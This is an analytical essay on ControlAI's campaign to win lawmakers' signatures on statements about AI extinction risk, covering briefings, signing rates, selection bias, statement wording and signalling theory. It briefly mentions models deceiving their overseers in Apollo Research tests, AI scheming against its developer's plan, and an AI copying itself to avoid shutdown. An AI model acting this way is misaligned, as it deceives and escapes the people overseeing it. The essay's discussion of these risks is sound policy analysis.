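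Solender also quotes a senior House Democrat who would say only anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This is only one person, but the example shows that lawmakers can hide disbelief as well as concern. In a party where alarm about AI has become the respectable position, a confidential survey might find less concern than lawmakers' speeches suggest.

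Many Republicans openly doubt the warnings. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz called them an attempt by giant companies to get the government to lock in their dominance. Senator Rick Scott said companies asking for regulation really want to avoid competition, and that people with families should not be building something that will kill them.

Lawmakers do not necessarily voice fears of extinction in less public settings either. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Rep. Dave Min's website, reports that members' worries at a House subcommittee's low-profile roundtable in April 2026 included federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, AI-generated pornography of real people, and military AI that refuses on moral grounds to kill, though the discussion did become existential in places. A campaigner who had heard only that lawmakers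 met quietly and shared their fears about AI could easily have overestimated how many were thinking of extinction.

### Misjudging voters and misjudging colleagues

Politicians often misjudge what voters think. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) used surveys in which 3,765 American politicians estimated support for various policies in their own districts. Compared with polling estimates, politicians of both parties in 2014 overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans were furthest off. One likely reason is that Republican voters were contacting their legislators more. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) found similar errors among about 100 senior congressional staff, with larger errors among those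 who relied more on conservative and business groups for information.

Something similar could be happening with AI in Britain. lgonza and a co-author counted nearly nine industry voices for every one from outside industry at AI-related meetings in the government's technology department. A minister who mainly meets AI companies may well underestimate how worried voters are.

Voters misjudge one another too. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half*. Major climate policies had the support of 66 to 80 percent of Americans, but the average guess of that support was between 37 and 43 percent.

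These studies show that large errors about other people's opinions are common, but none of them asked lawmakers about other lawmakers. Lawmakers talk to each other every week, so they might judge colleagues better than they judge voters. A campaign needs to show a poll to an MP who wrongly thinks voters are indifferent, but if the MP is wrong about colleagues, it needs to show the names of those who are concerned.

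ControlAI has one piece of evidence that lawmakers do not know what their colleagues think. When its staff first showed the statement to some MPs and staffers, everyone predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", as García Martínez (2026) recalls in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*. More than 100 parliamentarians have since signed. The prediction was wrong, but it was about what colleagues would do, and most of those who signed were briefed first. The predictors may therefore have been right about what their colleagues believed at the time. Only about 7 percent of MPs have signed, so a prediction of "very few" would have been fairly accurate for the Commons.

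### Whether correcting the mistake changes behavior

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) corrected an error of this kind among 500 young married men in Riyadh. The men met in groups of about 30. Each said privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in the room thought they should. About 87 percent thought so, but roughly three-quarters guessed too low. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Of those men, 32 percent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of the rest. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives.

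Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter had much less success with politicians in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021). They repeatedly invited 2,346 legislators to look at a website showing what their constituents thought. Only 11 percent did, and those who looked became no more accurate about their constituents' opinions.

The Saudi men could hardly avoid the information, while most of the legislators never saw it. The men also learned how people in the same room had just answered the same question, whereas a legislator could dismiss a poll result as a quirk of the wording. Most of the men already wanted to do what the information made easier, but a legislator who learns that voters favor a policy may still oppose it, or have obligations to people who do. And because the legislators' beliefs did not change, the experiment provides little evidence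 of what they would have done if those beliefs had changed.

ControlAI's list gives lawmakers real information about their peers, as the Saudi experiment did for its participants, but lawmakers have to go and look at it, as in the American experiment. A campaigner can solve this by showing each lawmaker the list during the briefing. Even so, an effect as large as the one in Riyadh would be surprising, because the Saudi men signed up in private, while journalists and party managers can see which lawmakers sign the statement.

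### Which silences publicity can break

Publicity helps most with lawmakers who already believe in the danger but fear ridicule, because they need only to see that others have spoken out without serious harm. It helps less with lawmakers who are unaware of the danger. A colleague's name on a list may make them curious, but a briefing informs them directly and works even if nobody else has signed.

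If lawmakers doubt the risk, the effect of a list of signatories depends on who signs. A skeptic might reconsider if a trusted colleague with a background in computing or defense signed. But the British statement opens by citing the chief executives of AI companies, among others, and someone who shares Cruz's suspicions could take that as confirmation. García Martínez answers this objection by pointing to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who gave up valuable shares. A longer list of politicians adds little to that evidence.

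Other lawmakers treat the risk as a low priority. Solender's anonymous Democrat wanted a select committee on AI so that its members could "do that work for me". In Britain, one parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what a single member could do, saying it was possible to "go home very aware and still not know what to do". Lawmakers in this position need a specific task or pressure from constituents, which a longer list of names does not provide.

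The mix of reasons for lawmakers' silence limits how far a chain reaction can spread. Suppose that, of 100 silent lawmakers, 60 have never heard the argument, 20 reject it, 10 are too busy and 10 are afraid. Publishing names could bring in the 10 who are afraid fairly quickly, but most of the other 90 would need something else first. ControlAI claims that ignorance is the main bottleneck, which suggests a mix like this one, where briefings win most of the new support at the start and published names matter more once more lawmakers have heard the argument. An outside researcher could ask lawmakers who heard a briefing and did not sign why they didn't.

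## Briefing lawmakers, and how much they need to understand

ControlAI tries to inform lawmakers through meetings of about 45 minutes. When its staff began asking for these meetings in late 2024, they had no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez at first looked for parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. García Martínez then wrote to everyone else, which worked better than expected. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. A free explanation of a difficult subject is therefore useful to them.

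### From a cold e-mail to a signature

Much of the work is following up with lawmakers who haven't replied. A lawmaker who ignores two emails may just have a full inbox, so García Martínez keeps writing, politely, until a message arrives at the right moment. Nobody has been angry about this, and some lawmakers have said thank you. Before a meeting, staff can check Hansard, the official record of debates, for what the lawmaker has said about AI. Two staff members usually attend.

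They open by handing the lawmaker the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the list of people who signed it. If they opened with the bare claim that AI could kill everyone, the lawmaker would ask how, and a stranger from a campaign group has little authority to answer. García Martínez explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are (two of the scientists behind modern AI), points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and lets the lawmaker read the rest of the list. By then the lawmaker usually wants to know why people who build AI would sign the statement, and the campaigners can use the rest of the meeting to explain.

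The answer starts with the fact that developers train AI systems rather than program them line by line. García Martínez sums this up with the phrase "grown, not built", from *The Compendium* (2024) by Leahy, Alfour, Scammell and colleagues. The answer then turns to evidence that trained systems can misbehave. For example, in experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models, some models deceived the people in charge of them. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed such behavior.

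Staff can also compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to demonstrate safety before the public uses them. The comparison is easy to remember and makes a good case for regulation. It does little to support the extinction claim, since someone could want AI companies to prove their products safe because they worry about fraud or bad medical advice. It also obscures the fact that engineers can calculate what load a bridge will bear, while nobody can make the equivalent calculation for superintelligence, if ControlAI is right. A rule requiring that calculation would then ban superintelligence until somebody could make it, and a lawmaker might well agree to the rule without noticing this.

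Polls and newspaper articles help persuade lawmakers that voters care. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87 percent of British respondents wanted developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them.

Lawmakers raise some objections repeatedly. One is that governments could not even get videos of suicides off the internet, so they have no hope of managing something as powerful as AI. García Martínez replies that this is a reason to act before companies release the technology. Other lawmakers assume that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme, and staff explain that it only has to work out that its developer's plan does not serve its goal. When a lawmaker says that company boards will stop anything dangerous, García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly. That may keep the conversation going, but it proves little, because nobody thinks boards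 are perfect. The harder question is whether boards, regulators, insurers and customers would all fail to stop a dangerous system whose earlier versions had probably already caused some trouble.

At the end of a meeting, staff ask the lawmaker to sign ControlAI's statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested. García Martínez now raises possible next steps earlier in the meeting, so that lawmakers don't spend most of it hearing about a problem they cannot affect. Staff also intend signing to lead to further action. Of the about 150 meetings García Martínez held up to February 2026, 140 were introductions and the rest were follow-ups, some to advise on specific initiatives. Staff now argue for a prohibition more directly than they did at first. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had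 signed the statement, would ask the government to restrict superintelligence development and seek an international agreement.

Some lawmakers hear from experts directly. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties in September 2026, with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra as speakers, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). Speakers like these do not need to cite a list of names to be credible, and senators can ask them technical questions. All three, however, are on the worried side of the debate over AI risk.

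CivAI, a non-profit, demonstrates what AI can do. Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, has shown its tool to election officials across the state. "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you," Moore says in Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. It probably does, but it teaches the official about deepfakes. Campaigners cannot safely demonstrate superintelligence escaping human control, and an official shocked by a fake video may take the extinction argument on trust because the video was convincing.

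### How many meet, and how many sign

The number of lawmakers contacted is the hardest figure to establish. Andrea Miotti writes that ControlAI started in Britain with cold outreach to all of them. lgonza and a co-author put the 125 signers at about 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400, but counting every peer and every member of the devolved legislatures gives nearer 1,700. ControlAI has briefed more than 150, so if staff did contact every lawmaker, about one in ten has had a meeting.

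| Stage in Britain | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 1,400 to 1,700, if ControlAI wrote to everyone | |
| Briefed | More than 150 | About 10 percent of those contacted |
| Signed after a briefing | About 73 | 48.5 percent of those briefed who were not already supporters |
| Spoke or wrote publicly about the risk | At most 20 | At most 13 percent of those briefed |

Some of the 125 signers were never briefed, so dividing 125 by the roughly 160 meetings, which gives 78 percent, does not show what share of briefed lawmakers signed. The 73 in the table is 48.5 percent of 150 rather than 160, because some meetings were follow-ups or were only with staff. The last row is a maximum because one lawmaker may have made several of the 20 public statements that lgonza and the co-author count.

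About 50 signers therefore came by other routes, including e-mails from constituents. People on ControlAI's British mailing list have sent politicians more than 10,000 e-mails, and lgonza and the co-author estimate that these alone produced between 5 and 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 e-mails. ControlAI had roughly three people working full-time on British parliamentarians, so the campaign as a whole gained about 31 signers per adviser per year. For gaining signatures, hiring another adviser looks like a better use of money than collecting more e-mail addresses, though constituents' e-mails may also make lawmakers more willing to meet.

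MPs seem harder to win over than other lawmakers. Of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings, about 59 were with MPs or their staff, 49 with peers and 31 with the devolved legislatures. By May 2026, about 46 MPs, 47 peers and 32 devolved members had signed. That is about 0.8 signers per briefing among MPs and about one among the others, though these ratios are rough because they include people who signed without a meeting. Unlike most peers, MPs have seats to lose and party whips to answer to. But governments depend on the Commons, so MPs' support matters most for a ban.

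García Martínez describes three stages of growth in Britain. The first few signatures were the hardest to get. From about 10 supporters to 40 or 50, the list grew steadily with the number of briefings. After that it grew faster, because supporters introduced colleagues and MPs found it easier to get involved once they saw people they trusted doing so. The published figures do show growth speeding up. Meetings up to mid-May 2025 produced about two dozen signers, or four a month, and the list then grew by about 11 a month until it passed 100 around December. A better pitch and more meetings could explain this as well as the influence of existing supporters could, and the faster growth did not last.

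The British rates may not carry over to other countries. In Canada, one member of staff met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and ControlAI now claims more than 30 supporters there. That looks like a rate of about 30 percent, but the joint signature for the Bloc Québécois may inflate it. In the US, the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress (3 percent of the total) and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. In Britain, nine in ten of the introductory briefings were with lawmakers themselves. A convinced American staffer still has to convince the member, a step the British campaign mostly avoided.

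### Who says yes to a meeting

Lawmakers who agree to spend 45 minutes on AI risk are not a random sample of their colleagues. Suppose that in a chamber of 1,000, one-fifth are already inclined to worry about AI. In this group, 30 percent accept a meeting, and 75 percent of those who attend sign. Among everyone else, 5 percent accept and 10 percent of those sign. The campaign would then meet 100 lawmakers and gain 49 signatures, a signing rate almost exactly the same as the one ControlAI reports. But if it briefed all 1,000, 230 would sign, or 23 percent.

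Persistence reduces this bias, since a lawmaker who agrees after the sixth e-mail is probably less interested than one who answers the first. Introductions are likely to increase it, because people tend to introduce colleagues who think as they do. ControlAI could roughly estimate the bias from its own records by comparing lawmakers who accepted at once with those who accepted only after months of follow-up. If the second group signed much less often, lawmakers who never replied would probably sign even less often.

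The lawmakers who have time for a stranger may also have the least power, since people who run departments or important committees are harder to reach than backbenchers. ControlAI has reached more senior politicians than this would suggest. Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, signed the British statement, and Stan reports that 15 former ministers were among the 70-odd signatories of the September letter to the prime minister. Former ministers have influence and experience, but they no longer make government decisions.

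A campaign can avoid the selection problem by choosing at random whom to brief. Adam Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) describes two field experiments that did this in a US state legislature. Legislators were randomly assigned to receive briefings on particular bills, so the briefed group had no reason to be more sympathetic than the rest at the start. The briefings affected which bills legislators cosponsored, and positions also spread from briefed legislators to their officemates. Political scientists call this cue-taking, which means adopting a position because a trusted colleague or party leader holds it.

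These experiments are good evidence that a briefing can change what a legislator does, and they make García Martínez's account of trusted colleagues more believable. But we can't infer from them how large the effect would be for AI. State legislators often cosponsor ordinary bills and are seldom mocked for it, but signing a text about extinction is odd for a lawmaker. Sharing an office is also a much closer tie than belonging to the same party. ControlAI's 48.5 percent does not measure the effect of a briefing in Zelizer's sense, because some of those lawmakers would have signed if ControlAI had just e-mailed them the text.

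ControlAI could run a similar experiment in the next country it enters. Its staff cannot brief a whole legislature in the first few months, so they could send everyone the statement, randomly choose whom to invite to a briefing as well, and compare how many in each group have signed after six months. The legislature would have to be large, because if one in ten accepts and half of those sign, 300 invitations would produce only 15 signatures.

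### Borrowed expertise

Even if every one of those signatures resulted from a briefing, a critic could still find this worrying. Suppose a lawmaker who has used ChatGPT to draft a speech, and knows little else about AI, spends 45 minutes with two people from a group that wants superintelligence banned. The lawmaker sees a page of famous names, hears no expert who disagrees, and signs. The lawmaker then repeats a claim about the future of technology without being able to assess it, and later receives a bill drafted by the same group. If the bill's definitions are bad, or the danger is much smaller than the group believes, nobody in this process is likely to notice.

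Some of the campaigners' own material supports this criticism. García Martínez recommends a pitch with little technical detail, because lawmakers forget complicated arguments and are reluctant to speak about what they cannot repeat. This is sensible advice for getting lawmakers to speak, but a person can repeat "grown, not built" without understanding it. *Cheat Sheet*, a one-page guide for volunteers who meet congressional offices, lists statistics to mention, including the number of scientists and other notable figures who signed the extinction statement and the 10 to 25 percent chance that the head of Anthropic gives to a civilizational catastrophe. Every number on the list favors the campaign, and the list omits how many researchers think the danger is small.

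Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who is leading the campaign there, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that the leading companies are rushing to build superintelligence even though they admit it might put humanity's survival at risk. That is an accurate account of what the companies have said. Berger did not explain how superintelligence would come to threaten anyone, though a short newspaper interview is not a test of how much a lawmaker understands. Berger also complained that Britain relies on American and Chinese models, and counted serious investment in British AI as part of success, along with guardrails and formal recognition of the threat. A country could consistently fund its own AI and forbid superintelligence, but someone would have to decide which AI counts as superintelligence.

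The usual reply is that lawmakers rely on experts all the time. MPs vote on medicines without checking the pharmacology, and this is widely accepted. Lawmakers can also hire experts. Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, describes advising Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024, after a doctorate in machine learning and almost two decades at a NASA laboratory. Relying on experts works well for medicines because most pharmacologists agree about most drugs, and a regulator has already reviewed the evidence where they do not. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by Bengio which acknowledges that people could lose control of AI, is a little like a regulator's verdict, but AI experts do not agree as widely as pharmacologists do.

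*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Most nevertheless thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The survey dates from late 2023, before AI could do most of what it does now, and only about 15 percent of those invited took part. AI researchers are also not necessarily good at forecasting how AI will affect the world. Still, the survey contradicts two claims a lawmaker might hear in a meeting: that experts agree AI will probably kill everyone, and that only cranks worry about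 it.

The most eminent researchers also disagree, so a lawmaker can't settle the matter by deferring to them. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun, who thinks the extinction warnings are badly mistaken. LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate and that engineers can design AI systems with safe objectives. He and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell publicly debated Bengio and Tegmark in Toronto in 2023, arguing that AI is not an existential threat. A lawmaker who hears about Hinton and Bengio but not LeCun will get a misleading picture of the field, even if what they hear is true.

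An honest briefing could include LeCun's view without weakening the case for concern as much as campaigners might fear. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the skeptics are right and the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000, and a 20 percent chance that the worried experts are right and the risk is 1 in 5. The lawmaker's own estimate should then be about 4 percent, and almost all of it comes from the view the lawmaker thinks is probably wrong. To dismiss the danger, the lawmaker would have to be nearly certain that Hinton and Bengio are mistaken, and a person who cannot follow the technical argument has no good basis for that certainty. The same reasoning would let any group of alarmists get its way by naming a large enough number, so it works only if there is good reason to give the worried experts a 20 percent chance of being right. I think few people would deny that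 these experts' view deserves some weight.

Cue-taking makes the problem of shared sources worse. In most legislatures, on most subjects, a few members study the issue and the others follow them. This can work well, but the followers need to know how many members formed their judgments independently. If about 73 of the British signers learned about extinction risk from the same small team, using much the same pitch, a colleague who treats them as 73 independent opinions is counting one source many times. Camrose's signature is more informative, because a former minister for AI had other ways to learn about the subject.

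### What a lawmaker should be able to answer

How much lawmakers need to understand depends on what they are about to do. To acknowledge publicly that AI might cause extinction, they need to know only roughly why serious people think so, and that other serious people disagree. An interviewer could test a lawmaker's understanding by asking, "Why can't the company just program it not to do that?" Someone who understood the briefing can explain how training differs from programming. The interviewer could also ask, "Which expert do you think makes the best case against you?" Both questions should come a few months after the briefing, when the lawmaker has had time to forget what was said. García Martínez would presumably accept the first as a fair test, since the briefings are supposed to leave lawmakers able to explain the issue in their own words.

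Lawmakers need to understand more to choose a policy than to acknowledge the risk. A lawmaker who is right about the danger can still support the wrong remedy, such as a national ban that only moves the research abroad. Questions about policy should therefore focus on consequences: "What would a ban stop that a licensing system would allow?", "What would Britain lose by it?" and "What would you do if the United States refused to join?" A lawmaker who can answer only that the risk is too high has a reason to act, but not yet a reason to choose a ban. Berger's hopes for British AI suggest also asking supporters of a ban whether it would outlaw any project they want the government to fund.

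Definitions are the hardest part, and disputes over them have already begun. Few legislators write their own. The quickest way to test whether a bill's sponsor understands its definitions is to describe a system and ask both the sponsor and the lawyer who drafted the bill whether the law would cover it. The system might be an AI that outperforms every mathematician but cannot run a small business, or an AI of middling ability that copies itself to other computers when somebody tries to shut it down. If the sponsor and the lawyer give different answers, the sponsor does not know what the bill does.

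In Britain, much of the help lawmakers get with this has come from the campaign. ControlAI had parliamentary lawyers prepare a full draft bill, which it offers to any member willing to introduce it. Eleven MPs signed the amendment on shutting down dangerous AI systems, which Alex Sobel drafted with ControlAI's input. Campaign groups write draft laws on many subjects, and a good draft from one of them is better than a bad draft from somebody neutral. But a backbencher with four staff, most of them answering constituents' letters, cannot easily check a draft's quality. Before sponsoring such a bill, a member would do well to ask a technical adviser with no connection to ControlAI or the AI companies to list the systems it would ban by mistake and the dangerous ones it would miss.

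## Wording the statement, and whether signing it is cheap talk

Few lawmakers will sponsor a bill on superintelligence. Campaigners ask most lawmakers only to sign a short statement that someone else wrote. The British statement is four sentences long, and a lawmaker could agree with all four without wanting a ban.

### What the British signers agreed to

In the first sentence of ControlAI's statement, the only one that uses the word "extinction", signers report that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies want "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority. This is an accurate description of what other people have said, so even a skeptic like Yann LeCun could sign the sentence without contradicting himself.

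In the second sentence, signers praise specialized AI for its uses in science and medicine. Hardly anybody disputes this, but it may reassure a lawmaker who fears seeming hostile to technology. They give their own view of the danger only in the third sentence: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." The word "would" leaves no room for a harmless superintelligence. But the signers do not define superintelligence or say that anyone is close to building it, and a threat to security need not be a threat to everyone's life. A lawmaker who mainly fears that China will get superintelligence first could agree with the sentence and still want Britain's allies to build it faster.

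The statement ends with its request. Signers hold that Britain can get the benefits of AI and reduce its risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The promise is from Labour's 2024 manifesto, which committed the party to regulating "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This wording gives MPs reasons to sign that have nothing to do with extinction. A Labour MP is only asking the government to keep its word, and an opposition MP can point out that it hasn't. The text also doesn't specify what the regulation should contain, so a law that made a few companies report their safety tests would satisfy it. Ministers can even claim that regulation already exists. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing from a Christian campaign group, quotes a government spokesperson who answered that "AI is already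 regulated in the UK".

Descriptions of the statement tend to make it sound firmer than it is. lgonza and a co-author call it a statement "recognising AI extinction risk", although signers do this only at second hand. Fortune reported that the 125 lawmakers were backing a campaign for the government to formally recognize superintelligence as a security threat, but the statement contains no such request. ControlAI lists the signers as supporters of its "campaign on preventing extinction risk from AI", on a page where it also invites the public to call for a prohibition. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* quotes the statement and then Andrea Miotti, who wants countries to prohibit superintelligence, so a hurried reader would assume that the lawmakers agree with him.

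Some campaigners are careful not to overstate what signers have agreed to. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour politician who supports the statement argued for making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, but quoted only the sentence about binding regulation when describing what more than 100 parliamentarians had agreed on. Other campaigners would benefit from the same care, because a signer who feels misrepresented can ask to be taken off the list, and the withdrawal would probably get more attention than the signature did.

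### Texts that ask for a ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 is almost the reverse of the British text. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the whole statement as one sentence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The request is firm, but the sentence contains no reason for it. The reasons are in the statement's introduction and range from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to possible extinction. A signer need not share all of them. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, the signers include seven former members of Congress, who no longer faced reelection, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

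Neither condition sets a numerical threshold, so in two years a signer could decide that scientists agree and the public has been won over, and drop the demand without admitting to a change of mind. Still, the ban is the default and the companies would have to make the case for lifting it, whereas under the British text a ban is one form of regulation among many.

ControlAI put a firmer text to Canadian lawmakers in 2026. It defines superintelligence by its effects, in the same words as the British shutdown amendment. Almost nobody would defend building something that upends international stability by definition, so the remaining dispute is whether companies are building it. Signers take a position on that by affirming that several competing efforts are under way. The text again attributes the extinction warning to experts, but in slightly stronger terms. The experts of 2023 wanted extinction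 risk to be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while the Canadian text reports them as saying that the risk itself is "on par with nuclear war".

Canadian signers ask for an international prohibition but not for a ban at home, so a government could largely satisfy them by opening talks. The German statement is nearly identical, and ControlAI's English version of it still says that Canada should negotiate.

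The September 2026 letter to Andy Burnham is firmer than any of these because it backs a specific bill. Stan reports that signatories asked the prime minister to support Alex Sobel's bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, deploy or operate artificial superintelligence, and Pinsent Masons notes that offenders could face large fines or prison. A signatory who has endorsed that bill cannot easily claim later to have meant something milder.

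| Text | Request | Smallest step that would satisfy it | Lawmakers who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK statement | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | A law with modest duties for a few companies | 125 |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Prohibition until two conditions hold | A ban, though the text names no government | Seven former members of Congress, among others |
| Canadian statement | An international regime to prohibit superintelligence | Serious negotiations | More than 30 |
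| Letter to Burnham | Support for Sobel's bill and an international agreement | Government backing for a criminal ban | More than 70 |

A firmer text would probably attract fewer names, and in Canada it may have. More than 30 lawmakers supported the statement at its launch, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. ControlAI has briefed more than 120 there, so the rate is about one in four, roughly half the British rate. If the Bloc Québécois's joint signature counts as a single decision, the Canadian page shows only 13 decisions, or about 11 percent of those briefed. The British staff had several more months to follow up, which may explain some of the difference.

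In Britain, firmer wording seems to lose fewer signers. More than 70 members of the two Houses signed the letter, and 93 had signed the statement by May. Stan names five of the letter's signatories. Four of them (John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and Robin Butler) are also on ControlAI's published list of the statement's signers, but Floella Benjamin is not. If the same share of all the letter's signatories had signed the statement, then about 60 percent of the statement's Westminster signers went on to endorse a ban. Five names picked by a journalist are a poor sample, and anyone with both full lists could check the overlap in an afternoon.

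The British campaign asked lawmakers to sign the mild text first and the firm one almost two years later, while the Canadian campaign began by asking for a prohibition. Perhaps the mild text made British lawmakers more willing to sign the firm one, by getting them used to the subject and to being on a list. The same people may also have been willing to sign a call for a ban in 2025 if asked.

### What a signature reveals about a vote

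Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the standard analysis, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still be informative, provided the sender and listener want similar things. A lawmaker and a campaigner often don't. If signing would please worried constituents, a lawmaker has a reason to sign whether or not they would ever vote for a ban, so the campaigner learns little from the signature about how they would vote.

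Listeners learn more from a costly signal, because it is harder to send for someone who doesn't mean it. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) used the example of education. If able people find a degree easier to get than others do, employers can treat the degree as a sign of ability even if the courses taught nothing useful. Expense alone does not make a signal informative. If signing a statement cost £100, rich lawmakers would sign and poor ones wouldn't, and nobody would learn who supports a ban. A promise to vote for a ban works better, since opponents who made it would have to break it or vote for something they dislike.

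Suppose that 20 lawmakers in a chamber of 100 would vote for a ban. A campaign circulates a mild text, and 80 percent of these supporters sign it, along with 20 percent of the other 80 lawmakers. The list then has 16 supporters and 16 others, so a signer has a 50 percent chance of being a supporter. The campaign then tries a firmer text, which the same 16 supporters sign but only 5 percent of the others do. The list loses 12 names, none of them supporters, and the chance that a signer is a supporter rises to 80 percent.

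That is a favorable case, because a firmer text would normally put off some supporters too. If only 8 of the 20 supporters signed, along with 2 of the other lawmakers, each signer would still have an 80 percent chance of being a supporter, but the campaign would have identified half as many votes. Signatures are also weaker evidence when fewer lawmakers support a ban to begin with. If only 5 of the 100 lawmakers would vote for one, the mild text would attract 4 of them and 19 of the rest, so each of the 23 signers would have only a 17 percent chance of being a supporter.

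Nobody has published these rates for the real lists. They also make little difference at this stage. If half of the roughly 46 British MPs who signed would vote for a ban, it would have 23 votes, and if 80 percent would, it would have 37. Either way, it would need about 290 more for a Commons majority. The quality of the signatures starts to matter when a campaign chooses a sponsor for its bill or decides whether to risk a vote.

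lgonza and the co-author rate ControlAI's request as a high level of commitment, the same as that of Zero Hour, a campaign that asks MPs to back a particular climate bill. They give public support for specific legislation as an example of a high-commitment request, and the British statement names no legislation. The rating would be easier to defend on the grounds of ridicule. MPs and staffers who saw the text early on thought its mention of extinction would put everybody off, so the first signers took a real risk. But the whole purpose of the list is to make that risk smaller for the next person. As it succeeds, each new signature becomes cheaper and reveals less about the person who gave it. The first signer's name was a costlier signal than the 125th, even though both signed the same words.

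### Whether public words bind politicians

Signing a statement may carry little risk at first, but it could hurt politicians later if voters punish them for going back on their word. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. Michael Tomz measured it in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), in which more than a thousand American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In one version, the US president stayed out of the conflict. In another, the president threatened to use force and then stayed out. The invader succeeded in both, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

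Parties also keep their election promises more often than most people think. Robert Thomson and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that went on to govern alone kept the most. In Britain, governing parties at least partly fulfilled more than 80 percent of their pledges.

Neither finding transfers easily to a backbencher's signature. A governing party has a majority, ministers and a civil service to help it keep its promises, while a backbencher has one vote, which party managers expect to control. Journalists and opponents go through a manifesto line by line, but few voters will ever know that their MP signed something about superintelligence. Thomson and colleagues also counted only commitments specific enough to check whether the party had kept them. The signers of the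 British statement do not promise to do anything, so by that standard they have made no pledge. The statement does include a reminder of a pledge the government made, but that is an awkward example because, as LabourList pointed out, ministers had introduced no bill more than a year after winning the election.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubt that audience costs matter much even for presidents. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), they examined real international crises and found little evidence of such costs. Leaders rarely make threats clear enough to commit themselves, because they like to keep their options open. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said before. Both points apply to lawmakers and AI. The British statement is loose enough that an MP could sign it and then vote against a ban without contradicting it. Even an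 MP who had promised to support a ban might get away with changing sides if most constituents had come to think they would lose jobs under one.

Before the 2010 British general election, the National Union of Students asked parliamentary candidates to sign a pledge to vote against any rise in tuition fees. All 57 Liberal Democrats who won seats had signed it. Their party then joined a coalition government that wanted to raise the fees. In the vote that December, 21 of the 57 kept the pledge, but more voted for the rise. The party fell to eight seats at the next election, partly because of the fees, but by then students were already paying up to £9,000 a year. The pledge may well have encouraged the 21 who rebelled, but it did not outweigh a place in government for those who voted for the rise, even though it was far more binding than anything on ControlAI's list.

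### Informing colleagues without binding anyone

Campaigners can reply that they meant the signature to show other lawmakers that a colleague takes the danger seriously, and never meant it as a promise. According to its introduction, *Statement on Superintelligence* aims to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build superintelligence. Other lawmakers can act on such information even if the signer has promised nothing, just as people leave a theater when someone shouts "fire".

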